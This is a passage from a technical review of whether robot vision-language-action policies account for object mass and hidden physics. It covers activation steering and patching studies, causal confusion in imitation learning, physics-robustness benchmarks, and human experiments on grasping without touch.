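R is also insensitive to small changes. If both sets of runs vary with the same standard deviation σ and the added mass shifts the average action by δ, then R is roughly √(1 + δ²/2σ²). A shift of one standard deviation gives 1.22, but a shift of 0.2 standard deviations gives 1.01. The ratios near 1 therefore rule out a large adjustment but not a slight one. Every set-up used the same starting states, so comparing each full-carton run only with the ordinary run from the same start could reveal smaller shifts.

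### When mass did not matter in training

One objection is that these policies had no reason to use mass. Xu tested versions trained on LIBERO, where the containers weigh 5 to 68 grams. With a coefficient of friction of 0.5, a gripper can hold any of them with less than 0.7 newtons per finger, so one firm grip and one lifting speed work for all. The full milk carton needs about 3 newtons per finger. Training never rewarded a policy for preparing for such a load or for connecting the word "full" with a different lift.

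Xu largely agrees. Demonstrations mostly record whether a task succeeded, not whether the motion suited the object, which may favour using one motion for many objects. Xu proposes data or training goals in which the object's physical properties change the required motion.

The objection limits what the experiment shows about vision-only training in general, but it does not fully explain why these six policies failed to adjust their lift. Before LIBERO, they had trained on recordings of real robots handling objects of different weights. If they learned to adjust their lift from those recordings, the skill did not carry over. The policy that Xu, Zheng and colleagues trained to sort boxes by weight shows that a policy can act on weight when the task requires it.

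A policy can also respond to mass without anticipating it. *Ctrl-F* (2026) describes a humanoid robot policy that observes the object's state but receives no mass or force measurements. When an object's mass changed partway through a task in simulation, the policy commanded more force if the object became heavier and less if it became lighter, in every test. For boxes sliding along the floor, the force changed by 2 to 4 newtons per kilogram, as expected for coefficients of friction of about 0.2 to 0.4. For a box held between the palms, the force rose by 18.2 newtons per added kilogram, and most of the increase went into squeezing the box harder.

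This policy did not need an estimate of mass. A version trained with the mass fixed within each episode adapted just as well. Both adjusted the command when the object began to drift from its intended path, which is enough to adapt to a changing load. The policy also had the advantage over Xu's VLAs of receiving the object's state directly and outputting forces.

### Steering by internal features

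Researchers can edit a policy's activations while it runs to find out which internal information drives its behaviour. One early method for VLAs does this with individual neurons. A feed-forward layer outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors, Σᵢ fᵢ(x)wᵢ, where fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i. Each vector wᵢ favours certain words in the model's vocabulary, which gives the neuron a rough label.

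Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, selected neurons associated with words about being fast or slow and held their activations at a fixed value. In simulation, OpenVLA moved the hand 27.7% further on average when they fixed the "fast" neurons than when they fixed the "slow" ones.

They then trained π0-FAST on 120 demonstrations in which a real arm carried a toy seal at various speeds, with nothing in the instructions about speed. Holding the "slow" neurons produced the slowest commanded movements of any condition. Holding randomly chosen neurons had little effect. Holding the "fast" neurons also had little effect, possibly because the policy already moved at the speed it had learned as fast. The comparison covered 10 runs, and the robot carried out only the unedited commands.

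Something like the concept of slowness can therefore influence how these policies move. If a policy also connected heaviness with slowness, its neurons associated with weight should slow the lift. Häon and colleagues did not test this, but their method could with little change. The result might still be ambiguous because, as they warn, a "slow" group can mix neurons for moving carefully with neurons for being stuck.

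Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a probe to determine how large the edit should be. The probe predicts a feature from the average activation x as ξ̂ = Wᵀx + b. If the prediction is above a chosen limit ξ_max, the method adds the following vector to the activations:

u = (ξ_max − ξ̂)W/‖W‖²

The edit is the smallest change that brings the prediction down to the limit. If the probe predicts a lift of 16 centimetres and the limit is 10, the edit lowers the prediction by 6. This guarantees only that the probe's prediction meets the limit, so the researchers also had to check the robot's behaviour. The table shows how often π0.5 behaved as they wanted. They ran the wine bottle test in simulation and the rest on a real robot.

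| Desired behaviour | No edit | Changed instruction | Edited activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

Buurmeijer and colleagues also kept lifts above or below a height limit. Their probes read the hand's position and angle, the gripper's opening, and the corresponding commands, but not force or mass. The mug task does not involve weight either, since the aim was to keep the gripper's finger out of the coffee.

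Later work has changed the target of the steering or how it is controlled. *RoboIRS* (2026) pushes the activations of π0.5 and Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, towards those of successful runs. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a controller to adjust neurons during the task.

### Predicting what an action will do

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. Researchers can then read the concept with a probe, or change it by editing the activations along that direction. The idea was developed for language models, where the concept might be gender or the language of a text.

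Jeong and colleagues adapted it to robots, where the quantity of interest changes as the robot acts. A robot deciding how to move a mug needs to know how high the mug will be after the next few actions, as well as how high it is now. They therefore define a probe whose weights depend on the actions:

ψ(F_u(x)) = ⟨λ(x), γ(u)⟩

Here x is the physical state, u is a sequence of actions, F_u(x) is the state that u leads to from x, and ψ is the quantity of interest. The prediction is the inner product of the policy's activations λ(x) with the weights γ(u).

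The weights come from the signature of the action sequence, a list of integrals that records how much of each action occurred and in what order. In one of their examples, a vehicle's sideways speed is its heading θ times its forward speed v. If its turning rate is ω, its final sideways position is

y + θ∫v dt + ∫∫_{s<t} ω(s)v(t) ds dt

Suppose y and θ start at zero. Turning by 0.2 radians and then driving 1 metre moves the vehicle 0.2 metres sideways, but driving first and then turning does not move it sideways at all. The total turning and driving are the same in both cases, and only the last term depends on their order.

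Jeong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the physics, a representation with enough dimensions can support such a probe to any chosen accuracy. They do not prove that a trained policy has such a representation. They also prove that, for an idealised policy, increasing the steering strength α never lowers the expected value of ψ. An edit of strength α multiplies the probability of each action sequence by a factor proportional to exp(αψ), so the expected value of ψ changes with α at a rate equal to the variance of ψ, which is never negative.

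In a two-mug test of OpenVLA-OFT, a probe of the white mug's current height explained 64% of the variation in the mug's height after the next eight actions. Adding the part that depends on the actions raised this to 95%.

For steering, they worked backwards through the network that turns activations into actions to find the direction in which a small change in the activations would most increase the quantity, according to the probe. They compared this direction with the probe's own, which is used to read the current value, and with random directions. The table gives the median change, in millimetres, between a strong negative edit and a strong positive one, over 20 states per quantity.

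| Quantity | Through the action network | Probe's direction | Current value's direction | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand height | +9.8 | +0.4 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| White mug's height | +12.9 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Closeness of white mug to plate | +11.9 | +7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Closeness of hand to second mug | +9.3 | +1.7 | +2.9 | −0.4 |

Jeong and colleagues note that being able to decode a quantity doesn't guarantee being able to control it. The direction computed through the action network had the intended effect in 138 of 140 states, but the direction used to read the current value often had the opposite effect.

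All seven quantities they steered in the pretrained policy were heights or distances. They mention contact force in their introduction as an example of a quantity that matters to a robot, but none of their experiments tested force or mass.

Even successful steering by this method would not prove that the policy normally uses the quantity being steered. Working back through the action network can change almost any quantity that the actions affect, whether or not the policy normally takes account of it. The result shows that an experimenter can control the mug's height through the activations, but not that the policy chose its movements by estimating that height.

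### Editing an estimate or a command

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies MolmoBot, an open VLA, and offers a possible explanation for the reversed effects in the table. The paper distinguishes activations that estimate the current state, which it calls beliefs, from those that set a command. If an edit raises the estimated height of the hand above its true height, a policy aiming for a certain height will move the hand down, whereas editing a command upwards moves the hand up.

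MolmoBot's internal representation of wrist angle behaved like an estimate of the current angle. A single edit to it made the policy turn the wrist the opposite way by about 0.33 degrees per degree of edit, and an edit kept on throughout made it turn the wrist the opposite way by 1.0 to 1.3 degrees per degree. The representation of the gripper behaved like a command, since editing it could open or close the gripper, though the simplest version of the edit also moved the arm.

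This can test whether a policy uses a physical property without having to steer the robot in the intended direction. A policy that consistently corrects for a false wrist angle must be using its estimate of that angle.

In the same paper, a linear classifier used the policy's activations to identify contact between the gripper and the target object with 91.3% accuracy. It also performed well above chance when the experimenters moved the object into the gripper early or removed it during a grasp, so the activations do not just encode the usual timing of contact. However, the experimenters did not edit the representation of contact, so the paper does not show whether the policy acts on it.

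One of its experiments suggests that a different signal, the arm's stillness, can trigger the grip. When the experimenters froze the arm while it was reaching for the object, the share of steps on which the policy commanded a closed gripper rose by 43 percentage points. In the demonstrations, the arm probably stops when the gripper closes, so the policy may have learned to treat stillness as a sign to grip. It could then act on stillness even while its activations correctly encoded that the gripper was empty.

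### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those recorded in another. If the output changes, the replaced activations carried information that affects it. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations throughout one simulated task and inserted them while the policy was running in a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot followed the path of the recorded task. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

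They repeated the experiment with a real arm. With inserted activations, the arm performed the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on air or on whatever was there.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations encode a movement tied to positions in the workspace rather than a concept of the task. But they replaced activations in the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action network. Little computation remains after those layers, so the procedure comes close to replaying the recorded movements. Without inserted activations, the real arm went to the object's new position, which shows that the policy normally uses vision to aim. The method could still be used to study weight, by inserting activations recorded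 while lifting a full carton as the robot lifts an empty one. If the grip or speed changed, the activations would contain a load-specific command.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) gave π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 an altered instruction, such as "right plate" instead of "left plate", and then patched in the original activations one layer at a time. The change in the policy's error against the demonstrated action indicates how much each layer contributes.

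They also measured how much each alteration changed the overall arrangement of the activations, using a method related to Xu's similarity analysis for mass. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on the action but barely changed the arrangement. A small change in the arrangement therefore doesn't imply a small effect on the action, which is why Xu's low similarity scores for mass could not replace the lifting experiment.

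Patching every layer is slow, so researchers often estimate its effects from gradients. Wulff and Cangelosi found that the correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5. A gradient-based search of π0.5 could therefore miss the activations that carry information about mass.

### What an edit to force would have to show

No edit in these studies steers force or mass. The closest edit switches the gripper between open and closed, which changes whether it squeezes but does not set how hard.

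One obstacle is the lack of a reliable direction to edit. The probes that Tristram and colleagues trained on three VLAs gave no useful estimate of the size of the contact force, so pushing activations along the probes' directions would probably change other things. Another obstacle is the lack of force labels. Buurmeijer and colleagues found their directions from runs in which π0.5 sometimes behaved as they wanted and sometimes did not. Doing the same for force would require runs with a range of forces and a sensor to measure them.

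Contact is a better property to test first, because a probe can already detect it at unusual moments. An experimenter could edit MolmoBot's activations to signal contact while the gripper is still approaching the object. If the policy acts on contact, it should close the gripper or begin to lift too early.

For force, the experimenter would have to decide in advance which result counts as success. Editing the activations to raise the force they encode should make the robot press more gently if they encode an estimate of how hard it is pressing, but harder if they encode a command. Gentler pressing would be stronger evidence that the policy estimates force, because the robot would be correcting for an increase that existed only in the edited activations.

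## What happens when the physics changes and the picture does not?

Success rates fall steeply when researchers change hidden physical conditions, but most of these tests change other things as well. In the largest benchmark, the camera and the table also move. In another, where robots must throw objects of unknown mass, most attempts fail before the throw. The clearest evidence comes from simulations in which researchers made objects 100 times heavier without changing their appearance. Policies that usually succeed in more than nine out of ten attempts then succeeded in about six out of ten.

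### Why imitation favours the easier cue

*CIVIL* (2025) gives an example of how a policy can fit every demonstration for the wrong reason. A robot learns to make coffee from recordings in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. Suppose the bowl is always 20 centimetres to the right of the cup. If x is the cup's position and y the bowl's, the hand can aim for wx + (1 − w)(y − 20) with any value of w and the training error is zero. If someone then moves the bowl by 10 centimetres, the hand misses the cup by 10(1 − w) centimetres, so its aim is unaffected only if w = 1, which means the policy ignores the bowl.

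Mass and appearance can be linked in the same way, and a policy can then reach the same training error by relying on either. Which one it relies on depends on other features of training. For example, gradient descent on a linear model that starts with zero weights finds the solution with the smallest weights, which relies more on whichever cue varies more.

Suppose heavy and light cups differ by 10 units in a colour feature and by 1 unit in a feature that measures how far soft fingers sag. A linear policy has to raise its grip by 1 unit for heavy cups. The smallest weights that do this are 10/101 for colour and 1/101 for sag, so colour supplies 99% of the change. If a heavy cup has the light cups' colour, the policy makes 1% of the correction it needs, although the sag is visible. Real policies are not linear, but the example shows why a policy may not rely on the right cue even when its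 images contain it.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known account of this problem. It describes two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a person. One receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks fit the recordings well, but the one that sees the light drives badly because it learns to brake only when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

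Something counts as a cause of an action if intervening to change it would change the action. Switching on the brake light by hand would not make the human driver brake, so the light is not a cause of the driver's braking. A policy that relies only on true causes keeps choosing the right action under any such intervention.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs of policies for simple control tasks and Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. In Pong, this made the policy better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings held out of training, but worse at playing. They also cite a driving simulation in which giving the policy the car's past path improved its predictions on held-out recordings but raised collisions from 3.4 to 6.5. Testing on held-out recordings cannot reveal the mistake, because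 the misleading correlation holds in them too.

An ordinary trial run would expose the driving network's mistake about the brake light, because the network's own braking controls the light as soon as it drives. But a robot that judges weight by colour could pass every trial in its home laboratory, because the blue paint misleads it only once someone repaints a cup.

De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can run with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then try different subsets in the environment, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. For the cups, trying different subsets would help only if some of the test cups did not have the usual weight for their colour.

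Later work found the problem in more realistic settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that receive a history of observations and learn to repeat their previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several versions of the problem in robot arms, including policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. According to the paper, each version has so far needed either its own fix or a general but expensive one, which is to have an expert give corrections while the robot runs. In one case it analyses, copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so no amount of data removes the shortcut, as with the blue cups.

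### Thirteen changes at once

*RoboTwin-Phys* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of changed physics so far, with 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At the start of each attempt, the simulator draws values for 13 physical attributes and keeps them fixed until the end. An object's mass can range from an eighth of normal to four times normal, its centre of mass can shift by up to 1.5 centimetres along each axis, and the coefficient of friction can range from 0.01 to 1.25. Nine sensitive tasks have narrower ranges for some attributes. An attempt counts only if an expert planner has already completed the task under the same conditions, which rules out impossible cases.

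The table gives success rates for three world-action models (Fast-WAM, Motus and FACT) and two vision-language-action models.

| Policy | Nothing varied | Looks and layout varied | Physical conditions varied too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 91.9% | 91.8% | 44.2% |
| Motus | 88.7% | 87.0% | 39.6% |
| FACT | 88.4% | 86.6% | 39.1% |
| Galaxea-VLA | 93.7% | 92.8% | 37.8% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 76.8% | 31.6% |

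Varying looks and layout lowered success rates by at most 6 percentage points. When the physical conditions varied too, success rates fell from 77–93% to 32–44%. Zhang, Ye and colleagues conclude that robustness to physical conditions is a separate ability that visual tests do not measure.

Mass and friction may account for only part of the fall, because several of the 13 attributes are geometric. The camera can move by up to 10 centimetres or turn by up to 10 degrees. The table can be up to 8 centimetres lower than usual and tilt by up to 2 degrees, and objects can shrink to 85% of their normal size. A policy that has learned to reach for a cup at one height may miss it on a lower table, whatever the cup weighs. All 13 attributes vary together, and the paper reports no score for any of them alone. Some of the difference may also come from how each group ran its tests, because the scores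 in the first two columns are from other groups' published evaluations.

The results for individual tasks give a further reason for doubt. Shaking a bottle was among the most robust tasks, with success rates of 68% to 87%, even though it should depend heavily on grip, since a heavier or more slippery bottle is easier to drop. Moving a stapler onto a pad, which requires accurate placement, succeeded in 0% to 24% of attempts. Position errors explain this pattern at least as well as force errors do. The evidence is only suggestive, because the paper does not give each task's score under normal physics.

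In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of the robot's set-up at a time and left the objects' physics almost untouched. Average success across eight policies fell from 93% in the normal set-up to 45% when they moved the camera 20 degrees around the workspace and up to a fifth nearer or farther. When they raised or lowered the table by 1 to 10 centimetres, average success was between 56% and 92%, depending on the policy. The camera shift was probably larger than most of those in RoboTwin-Phys, so it would be wrong to blame the camera for the whole fall in success there. Rerunning RoboTwin-Phys with changes only to mass, centre of mass and friction would show how much of the fall comes from those properties.

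### Throwing objects that look alike

In *PhyDEX*, a benchmark by Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2026), a simulated arm has to pick up an object and throw it into a container beyond its reach. The objects' mass varies from half to twice the normal value, independently of their appearance, and their friction and centre of mass vary too. The training data contains 35,357 successful throws under these conditions, so an object's appearance is never a precise guide to its mass.

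If air resistance is ignored, an object's mass affects a throw only before the release. An object that leaves the hand at position p with velocity v is at p + vτ + ½gτ² after time τ, whatever its mass. Before the release, a heavy object can slip in the gripper and makes the arm lag behind its commanded path. A small lag is enough to spoil a throw. An object thrown at 45 degrees and 3 metres per second to a target at the same height travels v²/g, or 92 centimetres. If the arm is 5% too slow at the release, the object lands 9 centimetres short.

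Vo and colleagues trained three policies and tested each one 50 times on each of nine tasks. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts, and DynamicVLA, a small model built to react quickly, succeeded in 0.2%. ForceVLA, which also receives readings from a wrist force sensor, succeeded in 2.4%.

About 89% of these failures happened before the throw began, so they provide little evidence about throwing: the arm made no progress towards the object (28.8%), arrived in a pose from which it could not grasp (22.0%), or failed to secure the object or dropped it (38.5%). Only about 21% of attempts reached the throw, so even perfect throwing would have raised overall success no higher than that. Some of the drops may still have a physical cause, since a grip that holds a light object can lose a heavy one.

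Early failures like these are also common under normal physics. In *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2025), a version of π0 moved its gripper to the right object in 84.5% of attempts at simulated tasks, many with unfamiliar objects or wording. It grasped the object in 54.4% of attempts and completed the task in 30.4%.

Of the throws that took place in PhyDEX, only 5.6% went in. Poor estimates of mass would explain that, but so would poor aim or timing. When Vo and colleagues switched off all randomisation, including changes in camera, lighting and starting position, ForceVLA averaged 35.3% on throws at a single fixed target and GR00T N1.7 averaged 9.3%. The task is evidently hard for these policies even when objects keep their normal mass.

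More direct evidence comes from a test in which Vo and colleagues added each object's true physical properties to the policies' inputs. The test used uniform objects and a single fixed target. The success rate rose by 12.5 percentage points for GR00T N1.7 and 24 for ForceVLA, and did not change for DynamicVLA. This suggests that GR00T N1.7 and ForceVLA can use physical properties given as numbers, and that they were not getting the same information from their usual inputs.

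Two details weaken the result. The paper describes the gain as roughly a doubling, which implies starting points of about 12% and 24%, but its main results for the same task are 6% and 10%, so the conditions probably differed. There was also no control in which the policy received another object's properties. Such a policy should do no better than one that received none, and checking this would show that the values mattered, not just the retraining with an extra input.

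### Three identical cubes

Vo and colleagues also ran a test on a real arm with three 3D-printed cubes that look the same. One is uniform, one has a metal insert near a corner, and one is hollow and light. They also put low-friction tape on the gripper's fingers for the light cube. They recorded 300 demonstrations with each cube and gave each trained policy 50 attempts per cube.

| Cube | GR00T N1.7 | DynamicVLA | ForceVLA |
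|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16% | 0% | 58% |
| Metal insert | 12% | 0% | 56% |
| Hollow, with slippery fingers | 4% | 0% | 40% |
| Average | 10.7% | 0% | 51.3% |

Vo and colleagues attribute ForceVLA's lead to its force sensor, which registers the cube's weight once the gripper has picked it up. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in architecture and in what they learned before this task. ForceVLA led by 42 percentage points on the uniform cube and by 36 on the light one, so its lead did not grow when the physics changed. We would see the same pattern if ForceVLA were simply better at throwing.

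The pattern does not rule out a benefit from the sensor either. A policy trained on all three cubes has to identify which one it is holding, even when that is the uniform cube, so force readings could help equally with each. Retraining ForceVLA without force readings would isolate the sensor's contribution.

GR00T N1.7's success rate fell from 16% to 4%, a difference of six throws, which could be chance. The light cube was always tested with slippery fingers, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The tape may also have been visible to the wrist camera, in which case the pictures differed slightly.

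### Missing or ignored

When the physics changes, a policy can fail because its inputs do not contain the quantity that changed. It then needs another sensor or a longer memory. If the inputs do contain the quantity but the policy does not use it, the policy needs different training. The table applies this distinction to the results so far.

| Result | Was the quantity in the inputs? | Kind of failure |
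|---|---|---|
| Identical cubes, before the grasp | No | Missing |
| Identical cubes, GR00T N1.7 during the throw | Perhaps, if the weight visibly affected the arm's motion | Undecided |
| RoboTwin-Phys, lower table or moved camera | Yes, in the images | Not used correctly |
| RoboTwin-Phys, mass and friction | Not before contact; perhaps afterwards | Undecided |
| Xu's heavier containers | Yes, roughly, through words or visible contents | Ignored |

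Before the grasp, the images are identical, so a policy can't use them to detect the physical difference, and its failure reflects the robot's sensors rather than what the network learned. With Xu's containers, however, the policies did receive a clue to the weight.

The undecided cases depend on how much recent history a policy receives, because a cube's heavy weight may be detectable only from the difference between the robot's recent commands and its motion.

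### What a memory of the lift could change

In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how much that recent motion reveals. They took five trained policies for LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks that included Xu's containers, kept their weights fixed, and changed the physics without changing the images. In some tests, objects were 100 times heavier. In others, a hidden load of 35 newtons pulled on the arm, a joint was weak, or the controller responded late.

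With objects 100 times heavier, the five policies succeeded in 55% to 63% of attempts. In Cui and colleagues' tests, four of the same five models had succeeded in 92% to 97% of attempts at LIBERO tasks under normal conditions. Nothing visible had changed, so the camera and table cannot explain this drop, though they might explain the one in RoboTwin-Phys. But the change in mass is extreme, turning a 68-gram LIBERO container into a 6.8-kilogram one, and more than half of the attempts still succeeded.

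RoboAda then adds a correction between the policy and the arm. It works in a loop:

1. The policy outputs a short series of planned movements, and the arm carries them out.
2. A small network, trained on the normal robot, looks at how the arm actually moved and works out which commands would have produced that motion on the normal robot.
3. The system compares these commands, ν, with the ones it really sent, x. If the arm moved half as far as it should have, ν = 0.5x.
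4. It adjusts the next commands so that the arm follows the plan.

In the simplest case, the system fits ν = ax + b for each direction of movement, where x is the commanded motion and ν is the actual motion. If a load pulls the arm down so that a = 1 and b = −0.4 centimetres per step, the arm needs a command of 1.4 centimetres to rise by 1 centimetre in one step. The system also considers two other explanations, that nothing has changed and that the response depends on the arm's state, as it does when a load appears at the moment of grasping. The system weights each explanation by how well it predicted the latest motion, which prevents strong reactions to random noise.

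The correction raised success with the heavy objects to between 64.5% and 76.5%. Across eleven kinds of physical change and all five policies, average success rose from 27.8% to 62.9%. The correction uses only the planned commands and the arm's own motion, without force readings or images. After a grasp, the fitted values showed a downward offset when the object was heavy, but not when the controller was softer.

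The robot's recent motion therefore contained usable information about the load, but the frozen policies did not compensate for the load. A policy with no record of its last commands cannot tell how far the arm has fallen short of them, so this failure does not show that the policies ignored the information. The information was available only over a few series of movements, not at any single moment. With a longer input window, the policies would have the information but would still have to learn to use it.

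A policy given memory may not learn to use it well. A history of observations also reveals the previous action, which copycat policies use as a shortcut. Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared their method, RoboAda, with one that learns to infer hidden conditions from recent motion, an approach first used for walking robots. On Cosmos Policy, the motion-based method raised success under changed physics from 33.0% to 44.8%, while RoboAda reached 69.6%. The motion-based method also lowered success by more than 5 points when nothing had changed. The policy that sorted identical-looking boxes by weight did learn to use its past commands, on a task where nothing else distinguished the boxes.

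Memory cannot help a policy with its first grip on a sealed carton, because the policy has not lifted that carton before. But the policy could estimate the carton's mass during the first lift and use that estimate the next time it lifts the same carton.

Researchers can also check whether such an estimate follows the physics by changing only the picture. *T2-z* (2026) describes a model that uses interaction to infer hidden properties of its surroundings, such as the friction of a table on which a robot pushes a block. One test shows the same push against different backgrounds. If the model has inferred friction, its estimate should change with the table's surface and stay the same when only the background changes.

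### When only the picture changes

Most robustness benchmarks for robot policies run the reverse test: they change the picture but not mass or friction, and check whether the robot still succeeds. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven things, including lighting, backgrounds, camera viewpoint and the arm's starting pose. Changing the viewpoint cut π0's success rate from 94% to 16%, while changing the background cut it only to 79%.

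Newer policies do much better on this benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% averaged over all the changes and 98.2% on the original tasks, with π0.5 about 2 points behind on that average. Training on varied images is particularly helpful. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings, its success under new viewpoints rose from 56% to 93%.

A policy can become robust to changes in what the camera sees without becoming robust to changes in how the arm carries out its commands. Cui and colleagues tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus's variations. It beat the ordinary version when they moved or turned the main camera or changed its lens. When they instead made the arm carry out commands at the wrong angle or strength, the two versions scored within 2 points of each other.

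In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found policies that seemed to replay a memorised path. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they put a tin of soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. It made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

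Policies have improved unevenly since then. The table below shows recent results on two of LIBERO-PRO's tests, one in which objects swap places and one in which the task changes. It includes results from *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) and *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026).

| Policy | Objects swapped | Task changed |
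|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| *An Action Is Worth One Patch* | 9% | 5% |
| *Video Prediction Policy 2* | 42% | 48% |
| *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* | 58% | 57% |
| Singh and Kanjilal, smaller model | 59% | 52% |

The policy in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* succeeds in 98.4% of attempts when nothing has changed, so a near-perfect score on the original tasks is little evidence of what a policy relies on. The figures for changed tasks should be read with care because, as Singh and Kanjilal explain, common versions of the test software change the goal but give the policy the old instruction. They cite a re-evaluation in which π0.5 scored 26% instead of 1% when given the right instruction.

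To break the correlates in the training data, Singh and Kanjilal generated 132,610 simulated demonstrations and put the objects in new places in almost every one. They also gave the policy a list of the objects and their positions, which a separate network computes from the images. When they swapped the objects' positions in this list but left the images unchanged, success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was acting on the positions and not on a memorised path. It still succeeded in 86.5% of attempts after they moved the target by 28 centimetres, against 10.5% for π0.5. The two policies differ in both their data and their inputs, so the test does not show which difference mattered more.

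None of this measures whether a policy judges mass by appearance. The closest test recolours or reshapes objects, and π0.5 succeeds in about 96% of attempts. But the same firm grip works for every object in LIBERO, so a policy could misjudge the weight of every recoloured object and still succeed. To detect this, the test would also have to measure grip force.

Varying the training data also helps less with mass than with position. If an object's position varies, a policy can't rely on where the object used to be, but it can find the object in the image. PhyDEX's training data similarly removed the link between mass and appearance, but the images before the grasp gave the policy no other way to judge mass.

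## What do experiments that swap one sense for another show?

People who lose their sense of touch can still do many manual tasks by sight, but they are slower and often grip too hard. Robot policies without touch sensors do better on some tasks when they also receive a touch reading that another network has computed from the camera images and joint positions the policies already had. Those inputs therefore contained useful information about contact that the policies had not been using.

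Both results come from sensor substitution, the use of one sense, or an estimate computed from it, in place of another.

### Gripping with numb fingers

*Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes* (Ung, Magnotti and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which eleven healthy adults moved metal pegs between a tray and a pegboard, before and after a surgeon numbed the thumb, index and middle finger of one hand by injection. The pegs were 6 millimetres thick and the holes 6.5 millimetres wide. Before the injection, participants could distinguish two points on the fingertip that were 3 to 4 millimetres apart. Afterwards they could not do so even at 15 millimetres, the most the device could measure.

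All the participants still completed the task, but they took longer and pressed on the trays with different forces. Six of them also had an injection of salt water, which did not have these effects.

People with numb fingers used sight for part of what touch had done. In the five people whose non-dominant hand was numb, gaze normally led the hand by about 159 milliseconds while they placed pegs, but with numb fingers it led by only 73 milliseconds. They watched the peg as they carried it instead of looking ahead to the hole, and kept their eyes closer to the hand even when it was empty.

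The force sensors were under the trays, so they did not measure how hard anyone squeezed, but other studies did. Moving a held object up and down changes its load, and people normally tighten their grip as the load rises, without waiting to feel the change. *The effects of digital anaesthesia on predictive grip force* (2001) reports that people with numb fingers still tightened their grip at the right moment but used more force than they needed. Losing touch affected how hard they gripped much more than when they tightened. Sarusi's robot hand similarly held every cup without a force input, but squeezed more than twice as hard as it did with one.

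People with numb fingers sometimes grip no harder than usual. In *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, people lifted a 665-gram object with three or five digits. Nobody dropped it, and grip force was about the same with and without anaesthesia. The paper notes that earlier studies used a two-finger pinch and lighter objects, of 50 to 400 grams, and that feeling elsewhere in the hand or forearm may have helped.

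The weight alone could also explain the difference if numb people use the same firm grip for every object. Suppose they press with 8 newtons from each side and the coefficient of friction is 0.5. A 100-gram object needs only about 1 newton from each side, so the grip is eight times stronger than necessary. A 665-gram object needs about 6.5 newtons, so the same grip seems suited to its weight.

### Decades without touch

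People who lose touch through an injection had it minutes earlier and regain it within hours. Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019), in *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture*, studied three people who had permanently lost touch and the sense of limb position at ages 19, 31 and 31. Two had lived without these senses for 35 to 40 years and the third for 15. The muscles and motor nerves of all three worked normally.

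The three people without touch and six controls each reached for and lifted about 20 objects, from a 5-gram marble to a 320-gram cardboard tube. The people without touch moved more slowly, opened their hands wider as they reached, and varied more in how they held the object, particularly when it was small. They often stretched out the fingers they weren't using or folded them into the palm, which may have made the grip easier to see or simpler to control. One of them, IW, has said that he finds his fingers hard to control when the object hides them, and a held object can also hide a robot's fingers from its camera.

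Losing sensation impairs fine manual tasks most. Miall and colleagues cite a patient with severe sensory loss who took about 14 minutes to finish a standard pegboard test, ten times as long as healthy people. They also cite an experiment in which seven of ten people dropped an object when their fingertips were numb.

Sight can guide force as well as position. The review *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* describes a patient, GO, who had lost most feeling in his hands but could still press with different levels of force when asked. He relied on seeing what he was doing, and could no longer do such tasks after about 30 seconds without sight.

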